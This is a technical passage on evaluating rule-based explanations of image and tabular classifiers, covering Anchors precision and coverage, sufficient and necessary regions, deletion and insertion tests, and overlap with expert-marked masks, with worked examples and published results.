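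One remedy is to treat similar explanations as the same. SHAP, a method that gives every feature a score, has a true consistency of 1, because its scores always add up to the prediction minus a constant. On the income data the estimate was 0.02, since hardly any two people had identical scores. Rounding the scores to one decimal place raised it to 0.95. But on chess data the same rounding left the estimate at 0.00, and keeping only the sign of each score raised it to 0.33. Rounding also means that the test evaluates the rounded explanations instead of the original ones.

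Even an accurate estimate holds only for the population from which the sample was drawn. Dasgupta and colleagues divided the income data into two groups with different shares of high earners. Of four methods, Anchors had the highest consistency in one group (0.934) and SHAP had the highest in the other (0.885). Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that an explanation of an animal classifier could safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

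### Superpixel rules and other photographs

Measuring a rule's sufficiency requires a way to decide whether the rule applies to another input. This is easy for tables, because "capital gain is zero" means the same in every row, and for text, where one can check whether a word appears. But a rule about superpixels refers to the patches of one photograph. SLIC segments each photograph separately, so superpixel 1 might be part of a dog's head in one photograph and a piece of sky in another.

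The condition "this superpixel shows its original pixels", taken literally, is true of every unaltered photograph. The rule {1, 2, 3} would then apply to all of them, and its sufficiency would be the share that the classifier labels "dog". If that share is 2%, every rule for "dog" has a sufficiency of 0.02, whichever superpixels it names.

Requiring the same colours in the same positions leads to the opposite problem. Only the original photograph and near-duplicates of it would satisfy the rule, so its sufficiency would be close to 1 but the estimate would nearly always be 0. *The Shape of Explanations* (Mullins, 2023) defines a rule as a region of the input space within which the label stays the same, and coverage as the size of that region. A rule about exact pixels therefore has almost no coverage. Mullins developed this theory for tables, where a feature means the same thing in every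 input, whereas the pixel in row 80 and column 100 can show something different in each image.

A reader probably takes the rule to mean "the picture contains a head like this one". To test that on other photographs, a person or a program must first identify the ones that contain such a head. The matching step in MAnchors could do this, but Yu and colleagues didn't measure how often a matched rule held on the new photograph without further changes.

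### Rules about concepts and their positions

Another approach is to write the rule in terms that apply to any photograph. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme et al., 2024) does this with CoReX, a method for convolutional networks. These networks contain many filters, each responding to some visual pattern. CoReX assumes that every filter in the last convolutional layer stands for one concept, such as a spout. For each image, it works backwards from a class score to find how much each filter contributed and which part of the image the contribution came from. It discards the weak contributions and records the relative positions of the remaining regions, such as "above" or "left of". A program called Aleph then searches for logical rules that separate the images the network assigned to the class from the rest. One such rule is that a picture shows a teapot if it contains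 a spout to the right of a handle.

Finzel and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of images on which the rules and the network gave the same answer. It was between 0.986 and 1.000 in ten runs on four two-class datasets. But they appear to have scored the rules on the same images from which Aleph learned them, even in the runs with images that were new to the network. Aleph keeps adding rules until it has dealt with every positive example, so close agreement on those images is unsurprising.

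The way CoReX detects concepts may also favour agreement. Dasgupta and colleagues require that whether an explanation applies depends only on the input, not on the predicted label. In CoReX, a concept counts as present if it contributed enough to the network's score for the class, so the list of concepts already contains some information about the prediction the rules are supposed to reproduce.

Finzel and colleagues also tested whether the network needed the concepts in the rules. They first switched off the filters that CoReX had discarded as irrelevant, then also those that appeared in the rules. They measured the network's performance by its F1 score, which is 1 if it finds every member of the class without false alarms. The table shows four of the ten runs.

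| Task | Agreement between rules and network | F1 without irrelevant filters | F1 without irrelevant filters and rule filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or scrambled faces, new images | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Women or men, new images | 0.998 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots or vases, training images | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tumour or healthy tissue, new images | 0.998 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The network clearly relied on the concepts in the rules for faces, but it did just as well without them for teapots and tissue. The rules for teapots predicted the network's answer on 99.7% of the images, yet the network could recognise every teapot without any of the concepts in those rules. High fidelity therefore shows that a rule predicts the network's answer, but not that the network depends on the concepts in the rule.

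Concept rules can also fail because of a mistake in detecting the concepts. Finzel and colleagues describe a picture that the network correctly labelled "teapot" but the rules did not. The spout had not contributed enough to be listed as a concept, so the rule that requires a spout didn't apply. That rule may have been a good description of how the network usually recognises teapots, but the picture still counted as a disagreement between the rules and the network.

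Detection errors can make measured sufficiency too low or too high. Suppose a classifier labels every picture that contains a spout "teapot". A detector finds spouts in 100 pictures, but ten of them show vases with curved handles, which the classifier correctly labels "vase". The measured sufficiency is 0.9, although the true value is 1. Suppose instead that the classifier labels watering cans "watering can", whether or not they have spouts, and that the detector misses every spout on a watering can. The measured sufficiency is now higher than the true value. Anyone who tests a concept rule should therefore report how often the detector is right, preferably on images that people have checked.

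The concept names also come from people. CoReX finds a filter, and someone looks at images in which it contributed strongly and names it "spout". In the experiment on women's and men's faces, one group of images shared a concept that was actually an artefact at the edge of the picture. If someone had given that filter a more sensible name, the rule would have sounded plausible but been wrong about what the network had detected.

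### Rules about latent features

*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) describes ABELE, a method that uses neither superpixels nor named concepts. ABELE uses an autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image into a few numbers, called latent features, and another rebuilds the image from them. It used 4 latent features for handwritten digits, 8 for pictures of clothes and 16 for small colour photographs.

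To explain a prediction, ABELE compresses the image into a set of latent features and generates many similar sets. A third network, trained to distinguish real inputs from generated ones, rejects the sets that look generated. ABELE turns the remaining sets into images, labels them with the classifier and fits a decision tree that predicts the labels from the latent features. The rule is the path through the tree for the original image, which might be that feature 2 is below 0.3 and feature 4 is above 1.1.

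This rule can be checked on any other image by compressing the image and checking its features. But a person can't tell from looking at a picture whether feature 2 is below 0.3. ABELE therefore generates images that satisfy the rule, along with others that fall just outside it and get a different label, and shows them to the user. In one example, the classifier still recognised a nine that looked very similar to a four, as long as the top of the nine's loop was closed.

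Guidotti and colleagues defined fidelity as the share of generated images on which the tree and the classifier agree. ABELE had higher fidelity than LIME on all three datasets when the classifier was a random forest. With a neural network, LIME's fidelity was slightly higher, but ABELE's varied less from image to image. Fidelity, like the precision of an anchor, is calculated on images made by the explanation method, so it doesn't measure how often the rule holds for other real photographs.

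The generated images are also imperfect. For the colour photographs, the typical error of a rebuilt pixel was 20 on the images used to train the autoencoder and 45 on new ones. If the scale runs from 0 to 255, as it probably does, an error of 45 would be easy to see. The classifier may respond differently to a rebuilt image than to the original, and the tree learns only from its responses to rebuilt images.

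Training the autoencoder is harder for specialised images. Metta, Guidotti and colleagues applied ABELE to a network that distinguishes eight kinds of skin lesion, using a training set of 25,331 images (*Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*, 2023). With standard training, the autoencoder performed extremely badly, mainly because of mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing the same few images. They needed several additional techniques to get adequate results. If the generator collapses, a tree could agree perfectly with the classifier because the generated images show only two or three kinds of lesion. A fidelity figure for ABELE should therefore come with evidence that the generated images are realistic and varied.

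### Counting instead of sampling

Dasgupta and colleagues' estimates depend on which inputs happen to be in the sample. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, avoided sampling in 2019 by counting all the inputs that satisfy an anchor. They wrote the classifier, the rule and the set of valid inputs as one logical formula with true-or-false variables. A counting program then found how many combinations of values make the formula true. The precision is

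$$\frac{\#(\text{classifier}\wedge\text{rule}\wedge\text{valid input}\wedge\text{original label})}{\#(\text{classifier}\wedge\text{rule}\wedge\text{valid input})},$$

where $\#$ stands for the number of solutions and $\wedge$ for "and".

This works only for classifiers that can be turned into a formula of manageable size. Narodytska and colleagues used binarized neural networks, in which every weight and every signal between blocks of layers is either 1 or −1. They trained one network, with about 25 neurons per layer, on each of three tabular datasets (income, loans and repeat offending). They then computed anchors for 300 people or loans from each dataset, with a threshold of 0.95.

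Anchors estimated its average precision at about 0.99 on all three datasets, but the counts gave much lower values. The average gap was 0.13 for loans, 0.25 for repeat offending and 0.34 for income, which puts the true average for income at around 0.65. When Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule, the gaps fell to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20. They concluded that the quality of anchors "can vary wildly" from one dataset to another.

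The counts are approximate, because exact counting was too slow even for these small networks. The program guarantees only that a count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, with 80% confidence. In earlier studies its typical error was about 4%, which is too small to explain gaps of this size.

A more important reservation is that the count gives equal weight to every valid combination of features, however rare, while the Anchors software takes the features outside the rule from real records. A widowed 19-year-old with a doctorate matters as much to the count as a married 40-year-old with a school diploma, but hardly ever appears in the software's samples. Most of the average gap of 0.34 probably comes from this difference in distribution, since sampling error alone is unlikely to produce so large a gap when the search requires strong evidence for a precision of 0.95. The study is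 therefore better evidence that an anchor's precision depends on the choice of inputs than that the software miscalculates it.

### Obstacles to exact checks of image classifiers

Nobody can simply repeat this check on a large image network, partly because the formulas would be too large. Those for the networks with 25 neurons per layer already had between 80,000 and 290,000 clauses. Faster computers wouldn't be enough, because the method also needs a formula that is true of valid inputs and false of all others, and Narodytska and colleagues point out that such a formula may not exist for images. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and nearly all combinations of those numbers look like noise, so a count that included them would measure the rule's precision on noise.

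In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) consider rules that give each feature a range of permitted values. They prove that finding the largest such rule, even approximately, can require a number of classifier calls that grows exponentially with the number of features. By their formula, the worst case is on the order of 185,000 calls for 20 features and 155 million for 30. Checking an existing rule takes far fewer calls. If 459 random inputs within the ranges all pass, one can be 99% confident that at least 99% of all inputs in those ranges would. But these inputs are spread evenly over the permitted ranges, so for pixels they would again be mostly noise.

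A rule can sometimes be checked exactly, without any formula, on altered copies of a single photograph. With 15 superpixels, as in Seldon's tutorial, a rule that names three of them leaves 12 free. If an absent superpixel can be filled in only one way, $2^{12}=4{,}096$ copies satisfy the rule, and the classifier can label them all. If each free superpixel has an even chance of being kept, the share of copies given the original label is the rule's exact precision. This removes the sampling error, but the result applies only to copies of that photograph.

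## Sufficient, necessary and alternative image regions

A rule's precision, even when known exactly, measures only whether the named region is sufficient, meaning that the label stays the same when the rest of the image changes. A reader who sees the region highlighted may also assume that it is necessary, meaning that the classifier would change its answer without it, or that no other region would have been enough. An anchor implies neither. Many tests of image explanations measure necessity, so a correct rule can do badly on them.

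### A classifier with two routes to one label

In the same invented photograph of 20 superpixels, superpixels 1 and 2 show the dog's head, and 5 and 6 show part of its body. A different classifier returns "dog" if 1 and 2 are both present or if 5 and 6 are both present. The recipe still keeps each superpixel outside the rule half the time.

The rules {1, 2} and {5, 6} both have a precision of 1. If someone covers only superpixels 1 and 2, the classifier still returns "dog" because 5 and 6 are still visible. To change the label, one has to cover at least one superpixel from each pair, such as 1 and 5. The region {1, 5} is therefore necessary, but it isn't sufficient. The rule {1, 5} has a precision of only 3/4 because it fails whenever 2 and 6 are both covered.

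Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, turn these ideas into yes-or-no tests. A region is sufficient if the label stays the same when a fill covers everything else, and necessary if the label changes when the fill covers only that region. A complete region passes both tests. In each case, no smaller part of the region may also pass. {1, 2, 5} is complete because it gives "dog" by itself and covering it leaves only half of one route. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies the same definitions to medical images. It includes the size condition because a region with redundant pixels may be sufficient for the label but doesn't explain it.

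Every sufficient region in the example shares a superpixel with every necessary one. Kelly and Chockler prove that this holds for any monotonic classifier, meaning one that never loses the label when more of the image becomes visible. If the two regions shared no superpixel, removing the necessary one would leave the sufficient one visible, and the classifier would keep the label.

Real image classifiers are not monotonic. A ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled one photograph "ladybug" with a probability of 0.46, and a small set of its pixels was enough to produce the same label. Adding 10 or 20 more pixels from the photograph (the paper gives both numbers) changed the label to "eft", a young newt. A test that covers everything outside the region can miss such failures because it checks only one altered copy. An anchor's precision can reveal them if the recipe leaves some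 of the other superpixels visible, as Seldon's does.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Most published tests of this kind were designed for heatmaps. *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) describes the two common ones, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced with RISE, a heatmap method. The deletion test starts with the original photograph, replaces the pixels with the highest heatmap scores with a uniform colour, and records the classifier's new probability for the label. It repeats this with the next-highest pixels until none of the photograph is left. The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred picture and adds the original pixels in the same order.

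Both tests produce a curve of probabilities. If $p_t$ is the probability after $t$ of $T$ steps, the score is the area under the curve,

$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(p_t+p_{t+1}\right).$$

A good heatmap should have a small area under the deletion curve, because the probability falls early, and a large area under the insertion curve, because the probability rises early.

A rule doesn't give its superpixels scores to sort them by. The simplest solution is to treat its region as a block and record the label twice, once with only the region visible and once with only the region covered. To get a full curve, one can put the rule's superpixels first in random order, followed by the others in random order, and average over many orderings. The order in which the search added the superpixels is a poor substitute for scores. With the two-route classifier, for example, superpixels 1, 2, 5 and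 6 each have a precision of 5/8 in the first round, so which one comes first depends on chance.

The table shows the results for three regions, with the last two columns averaged over random orders.

| Region | Rule precision | Label with only the region visible | Label with only the region covered | Superpixels inserted when "dog" appears | Superpixels deleted when "dog" disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
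| {1, 2} | 1 | dog | dog | 2 | 8.3 |
| {1, 5} | 3/4 | not dog | not dog | 8.3 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 5} | 1 | dog | not dog | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The deletion test ranks {1, 5} best, although that rule fails on a quarter of the copies, and {1, 2} worst, although that rule never fails. A poor deletion score is therefore no evidence against an anchor. But it is evidence against using the anchor to claim that the classifier needs the dog's head, which matters to a user who expects something to hide the head.

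The size of a region also affects both tests. Only two of the 190 possible pairs of superpixels are sufficient, so a randomly chosen pair would rarely pass. But about 82% of all regions of 15 superpixels would be sufficient for this classifier. A test of a rule should therefore include random regions of the same size for comparison.

Real networks can behave like the two-route classifier. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective on several years of work by a group at Oregon State University, includes an example with a photograph of a school bus. The network gave "school bus" a high probability when the group kept only a small part of the picture, and also when they removed that part and kept the rest. The group had noticed that the deletion and insertion curves did not mirror each other for some photographs, which led them to look for several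 explanations of the same prediction.

### Pictures unlike the training data

Like the altered copies used to find an anchor, the pictures in both tests may be unlike the training data. The probability may therefore fall because the evidence is gone or simply because the picture looks strange. The shape of the missing part can also reveal the label. Vandersmissen and Oramas cite earlier work that could infer the class from the masks alone. Covering all of a dog's superpixels may leave a dog-shaped hole, and a classifier that still returns "dog" may have recognised the outline.

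Some heatmap methods benefit from strange images. I-GOS, an earlier method from the Oregon group, searched for a small mask that lowered the probability as much as possible when the pixels under it were removed. It tended to find masks that broke up important features without covering them completely. These masks scored well on deletion, but the pixels under them were often not enough for a confident prediction. The group's next method, iGOS++, also required the hidden pixels to be sufficient, which raised the insertion score from 59% to 72% on a 28 by 28 grid. The group concluded that insertion matters much more than deletion. The problem is worst with fine masks, so it should affect a rule made of a few large superpixels less.

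One reply to the objection is to retrain the classifier on images with parts missing, so that its training data includes such images. This takes a lot of compute, because each explanation method and each amount of removal needs its own training run. The test also then evaluates the retrained classifier, which may use features that the original ignored, whereas the user wants to know about the original.

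More realistic fills avoid retraining. Vandersmissen and Oramas tested the fill that estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds noise. It gave similar results to ordinary deletion but took much longer, because it has to solve a large system of equations for each picture. For the eight heatmap methods they tested on a ResNet50, the rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.70 and 0.93, where 1 means the same order. They therefore recommend weighing the fill's theoretical advantage against its running time. But agreement between two fills does not prove that either score is correct, since both fills could distort the classifier's output in the same way.

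Blurring takes less computation, but it may remove too little. The Oregon group found that the blur in some earlier work left enough of the picture for the classifier to recognise, so they now check that the probability for the fully blurred picture is close to zero. This check is useful for any rule, because if the classifier returns the original label for a picture made entirely of fill, every region will appear sufficient.

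### Disagreement between the tests

Vandersmissen and Oramas compared the eight heatmap methods on ImageNet photographs. With the ResNet50, integrated gradients, which measures how the output reacts to small changes in each pixel, ranked first for deletion but seventh for insertion. RISE ranked first for insertion and sixth for deletion. A study that reported only one of these tests could therefore have recommended either method, depending on the test.

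The tests also disagreed when Vandersmissen and Oramas looked at one heatmap method at a time. Photographs with better insertion scores tended to have worse deletion scores, with rank correlations between −0.64 and −0.72. They take this as a sign that the two tests use opposite criteria for a good explanation. But part of the effect may come from the photographs. If the classifier is very confident about a photograph, the areas under both curves tend to be large, which improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score whatever the heatmap shows.

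The texture of a heatmap also affects its scores. Gradient-based methods produce sparse maps, with high values on scattered pixels, while RISE and Grad-CAM produce broad patches. Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the sparse maps and repeated the tests. For SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image, the insertion score rose from 0.387 to 0.565, while the deletion score worsened only slightly, from 0.101 to 0.109. Blurring a map adds no information about the classifier, so the improvement came from the change in texture.

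They did not test rules, but superpixels are also broad patches, so a rule might beat a sparse heatmap on insertion for that reason alone. A fair comparison would first convert the heatmap into superpixel scores, for example by averaging within each superpixel, and then select a region the same size as the rule's.

### The number of sufficient regions in a photograph

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, measured how often a photograph has more than one sufficient region. They divided each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set into a 7 by 7 grid of squares and searched for minimal sufficient explanations for VGGNet, an older convolutional network. These are sets of squares that keep at least 90% of the original probability when everything else is black, and contain no smaller set that does the same. They used a beam search, as Anchors does,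 but with a heatmap to suggest which squares to add.

About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient set of at most ten squares, or roughly 20% of the picture. When Shitole and colleagues took the squares from Grad-CAM or I-GOS heatmaps instead, ten squares were enough for only about half of the photographs. A single heatmap therefore misses many short explanations. When the rest of the picture was blurred instead of blacked out, the same number of squares was enough for more photographs, perhaps because black creates artificial edges.

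Shitole and colleagues also report an average of about two explanations per photograph if no two may share a square, and about five if they may share one. The average of two doesn't fit the rest of their results. For their widest search, one table lists an average of 1.87, with two as the most common number. In another, 79% of the photographs have exactly one explanation and 18% have between two and four, which would make the average about 1.2. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* later reported that about 30% of 5,000 photographs have more than one explanation if two may share a square. This matches the 31% in the earlier paper's percentage table, so the percentages are probably more reliable than the averages.

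Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, repeated the search with a ResNet50 on 3,923 ImageNet photographs and compared it with their own method, MultEX. The percentages in the table are calculated from the counts in the two papers.

| Search | Network | Requirement for a region | Overlap allowed | Photographs with more than one region |
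|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shitole and colleagues | VGGNet | 90% of original probability | None | 18% |
| Shitole and colleagues | VGGNet | 90% of original probability | One square | 31% |
| Same method, run by Chockler and colleagues | ResNet50 | 90% of original probability | None | 30% |
| MultEX | ResNet50 | 90% of original probability and same label | None | 48% |
| MultEX | ResNet50 | Same label | None | 92% |

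The difference between 30% and 48% comes mainly from how the two methods search. MultEX uses a circular window rather than a fixed grid. It widens or moves the window until the visible part gets the right label, then removes pixels that aren't needed. Its regions covered about 8% of the image on average, compared with 14% for the grid method, so more of them fit into one image without overlapping.

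The increase from 48% to 92% comes from dropping the probability requirement. Anchors have no such requirement either, which suggests that most photographs have several possible anchors. But MultEX tests each region on a single masked picture, while an anchor must keep the label on at least 95% of many altered copies, so the share of photographs with several anchors could be lower. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* applies the 90% requirement to SLIC superpixels, which makes its test the closest to anchors in its choice of units. It also finds several sufficient sets for a single photograph, but it doesn't measure their precision on randomly altered copies.

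An anchor consisting of a beagle's ear is not wrong merely because a second run returns the muzzle or an expert marked another part.

Seeing several regions also helps people predict what a network will do. Shitole and colleagues showed 60 students pairs of partly hidden photographs and asked which of the two would get the higher probability. On average, students with a Grad-CAM heatmap got 5.3 out of 10 questions right, and those with an I-GOS heatmap got 5.4. Students who saw up to three sufficient regions, and how far the probability fell when single squares were removed from them, got 8.6. Another group saw only the sufficient regions, which Shitole and colleagues compare to the rules of Anchors, and scored significantly lower than the group that also saw the probability drops. This suggests that a list of alternative rules would be more useful if it also showed what happens when part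 of a rule is removed.

### Differences between types of network

*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) used the same kind of search to compare 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Some were convolutional networks and others were transformers, which can combine information from distant parts of a picture at every stage. After finding the sufficient regions, Jiang and colleagues removed squares from them one at a time and counted the smaller sets to which the network still assigned at least half of the original probability.

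| Network | Sufficient regions per photograph | Average size in squares | Smaller sets with at least half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50 with newer training (C2) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T, a recent convolutional design | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T, a transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S, a transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

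These regions must overlap, because eleven regions of about six squares each would not fit into a grid of 49. The counts therefore cannot be compared with the averages for separate regions.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks tend to rely on any one of several small sets of parts, while transformers combine more parts at once. The table supports this only for networks with newer training, since the original ResNet50 had fewer sufficient regions than either ordinary transformer. The last column shows a clearer difference between networks, as removing a square or two from a sufficient region usually makes the probability collapse for a ResNet50 but often lowers it gradually for Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T.

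That difference seems to come more from how the networks rescale their internal signals than from the choice between filters and transformers. Jiang and colleagues retrained versions of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, replacing layer normalisation, which rescales across all channels, with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately. The number of smaller sets fell by almost 80% in both networks. The researchers suggest that a few strong signals can dominate the prediction when batch normalisation is used.

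Rule precision counts only labels, so an anchor of three superpixels may look the same for both kinds of network. But one kind would still give a fairly high probability with only two of the three.

More recent results also show that each type of network needs to be tested separately. In 2025, Kelly and Chockler used the rankings from Grad-CAM heatmaps to build sufficient regions for a ResNet50 and a small Swin transformer. The regions covered about 5% of the image for the ResNet50 and about 61% for the transformer. With their own ranking method, ReX, the regions covered about 4% of the image on average over three networks, so the large region for the transformer comes at least partly from Grad-CAM.

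### Sufficient regions that look meaningless

A search for the smallest sufficient region can return one that nobody would accept as evidence, because the search does not favour parts that people can recognise. Carter, Mueller and colleagues proposed one such search in 2019. According to Jiang and colleagues, it works backwards from the whole input to select a subset of features that gives a similar output.

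Chockler and colleagues give an example in which a ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the sufficient regions they found included part of the racket. The third was a piece of the player's shorts, which had a slightly higher probability (0.25, compared with about 0.23 for the other two). A tool that returned only one region could have shown the racket and hidden the problem. In *You Only Explain Once*, Kelly, Chockler and colleagues (2023) report a milder case from an object detector, a program that finds and labels several objects in one picture. A foot was enough for the label "person", although they expect people would sooner have chosen the face.

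A strange region may reveal a shortcut that the network uses in ordinary photographs, or it may be an artifact of masking. The label's probability helps to distinguish between the two. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that a ResNet50 labelled "washbasin" with a probability of 0.6. The small region they found kept the label, but with a probability of only 0.04. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, a label can rank first with a very low probability if every other label's probability is even lower. To match the original probability, they needed 82% of that photograph, and about 53% of the image on average across their tests. Reports of a sufficient region should therefore include the label's probability.

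The best evidence of a shortcut comes from changing the data and retraining the network. The Oregon group trained a network to detect COVID-19 on more than 10,000 chest X-rays, and iGOS++ sometimes highlighted a printed character in the corner of the image. When the group blurred the chest and left only the character visible, the network still classified some images as COVID-19. The group then removed the characters from the data and trained new networks, which did significantly better on new X-rays. This improvement confirmed that the character had affected how the original network classified whole X-rays, which the blurred images alone could not show.

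## Comparing rules with regions marked by experts

A radiologist can tell that a printed character in the corner of a chest X-ray is not evidence for COVID-19. Many studies use this kind of judgement to score explanations. Experts mark the part of an image that they consider evidence for the label, and a program measures how well the explanation matches it. These scores tend to be unfairly low for rules, because Anchors looks for a rule with as few superpixels as possible, while experts usually mark everything they consider relevant.

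### What experts mark

Schuessler and Weiß (2019), in *Minimalistic Explanations*, showed photographs of seven everyday objects to four volunteers, who named each object and then marked the regions most relevant to their decision. Volunteers who were unsure what to mark were told to choose regions whose removal would make the object much harder to identify. Such regions are close to necessary, whereas an anchor is a sufficient region. One volunteer mistook a bottle opener for a key and circled almost the whole object in several pieces because the arrangement of the parts had mattered. Neither a list of regions nor a rule about superpixels can express that reason.

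Medical researchers usually ask something narrower. For CheXlocalize, a set of chest X-rays, radiologists drew masks of ten types of findings. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2024) compares explanations of skin-lesion classifiers with marked dermoscopic features, the visual details that dermatologists use in diagnosis. In *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, the study team outlined the lung fields. A rule whose region exactly covered one patch of pneumonia would match a mask of the pneumonia but cover only a small part of a mask of the lungs.

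Even a careful outline can leave out relevant evidence. In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) used a radiologist's outlines of brain tumours but noted that a tumour may also distort the brain's fluid-filled cavities some distance away. A classifier that relied on this distortion would be using a real sign of disease, yet its explanation would fall outside the outline.

### Disagreement between experts

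The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), which for two experts is the area both marked divided by the area at least one marked. *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data* describes chest X-rays on which several radiologists drew ellipses around abnormalities and boxes around the heart and lungs. For the boxes, the average IoU between pairs of radiologists was about 0.92. This is probably near the highest agreement one can expect, since the heart and lungs have clearer edges than most abnormalities. After the first round, the team discussed some X-rays on which agreement between the ellipses had been poor.

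Most studies then merge the markings into one mask. In *XAI Benchmark for Visual Explanation*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023) assembled eight datasets with such masks. For lung nodules, up to four radiologists had marked each scan, and the merged mask kept the areas that at least half of them had marked. For pancreatic tumours, a medical student drew the outlines and a radiologist corrected them, so there were no independent opinions to compare.

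A rule's score can change considerably depending on how the experts' regions are merged. Suppose that four experts mark the invented photograph of the dog, in which superpixels 1 and 2 show the head and 3 to 6 the body. One marks the whole dog, one only the head, one the head and superpixel 3, and one the head and superpixels 5 and 6. The average IoU between pairs of experts is 0.51. Keeping the superpixels that at least half of the experts marked gives {1, 2, 3, 5, 6}, a region that none of them drew. The rule {1, 2} has an IoU of 2/5 with this region, 1 with the area that all four marked, and 1/3 with the area that at least one marked.

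### Overlap measures that suit a rule

Let $R$ be the set of pixels that a rule names and $M$ the set that the experts marked. Then

$$\text{pixel precision}=\frac{|R\cap M|}{|R|},\qquad \text{pixel recall}=\frac{|R\cap M|}{|M|},\qquad \mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|R\cap M|}{|R\cup M|}.$$

Pixel precision falls when the rule includes unmarked areas, pixel recall falls when it leaves out marked ones, and IoU falls in both cases. Instead of IoU, medical studies often report the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. For a single image, a Dice coefficient of $D$ corresponds to an IoU of $D/(2-D)$, so the two measures rank regions in the same order.

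All four work for rules, which either include or exclude each pixel. Hit rate is the share of images in which a heatmap's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the marked region, so it doesn't work for rules, which have no highest-scoring pixel. Using the centre of the rule's region doesn't solve this, because the centre of a region that covers two ears lies between them. One could draw a pixel at random from the rule's region, but the expected hit rate would then just be the average pixel precision.

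Researchers must turn a heatmap's scores into a region before computing its IoU with an expert's mask. *LMeRAN*, a study of chest X-rays, uses every pixel with a score above 0.4. *LEMON* (2026) averages the IoU over a range of cut-offs. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) selects the highest-scoring pixels, taking as many as the expert's mask contains.

Cutting a heatmap to the size of the expert's mask uses information about the correct answer that is not used to produce a rule. Adding or removing superpixels to match the mask's size would create a different rule, with a different precision on altered copies of the image. If the mask covers six superpixels, a rule of two can't exceed an IoU of 1/3, while a heatmap cut to six can reach 1. As in the insertion test, it is fairer to cut the heatmap to the size of the rule and then compare pixel precision.

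### The conflict between coverage and IoU

For the two-route classifier, {1, 2} and {5, 6} are each enough for the label "dog". The table compares four rules for this classifier with two possible masks, one of the whole dog and one of the head. Superpixel 7 is background. All four rules have a rule precision of 1.

| Rule | Coverage | Pixel precision, whole dog marked | Pixel recall, whole dog marked | IoU, whole dog marked | IoU, only head marked |
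|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| {5, 6} | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 7} | 1/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/7 | 2/3 |
| {1 to 6} | 1/64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Anchors prefers {1, 2} or {5, 6}, because they have the highest coverage. With the whole dog marked, IoU prefers {1 to 6}, which Anchors would reject as needlessly long. In general, a rule that names $k$ of $m$ equally large marked superpixels, and nothing else, has

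$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{k}{m},\qquad \mathrm{cov}=2^{-k}.$$

Adding another marked superpixel to a rule raises its IoU by $1/m$ and halves its coverage. Because Anchors maximizes coverage, its objective favors rules with lower IoU whenever part of the marked region is sufficient for the label.

If experts mark only the head, the short rule {1, 2} scores 1 and the long rule scores 1/3. But {5, 6} scores 0, although it describes this classifier just as accurately as {1, 2} and the selection criteria in Anchors don't favor either rule. A study that ran Anchors once on this photograph could therefore report either perfect agreement with the experts or none.

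IoU also doesn't show what kind of error a rule makes. When the expert marks the whole dog, the rules {1, 2} and {1, 2, 7} have almost the same IoU (0.33 and 0.29), even though {1, 2} covers only parts of the dog and {1, 2, 7} also includes a piece of the background. Pixel precision clearly distinguishes the two, so any test of rules should report it alongside IoU.

Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar (2024), in *Evaluating the quality of visual explanations on chest X-ray images*, also criticise measures based on intersection. They prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If one treats each region as a uniform distribution over its pixels, the divergence from the mask of the whole dog is 0.46 for {1, 2} and 0 for {1 to 6}, so the measure still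 favours the longer rule.

Random regions of the same size are a useful baseline here too. The whole dog fills 30% of the picture, so a random pair of superpixels has an average pixel precision of 0.3. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases*, the marked tissue sometimes filled nearly the whole image, and LIME then usually gave low scores everywhere because all the regions looked alike. An anchor for such an image would have a pixel precision close to 1 whichever superpixels it contained.

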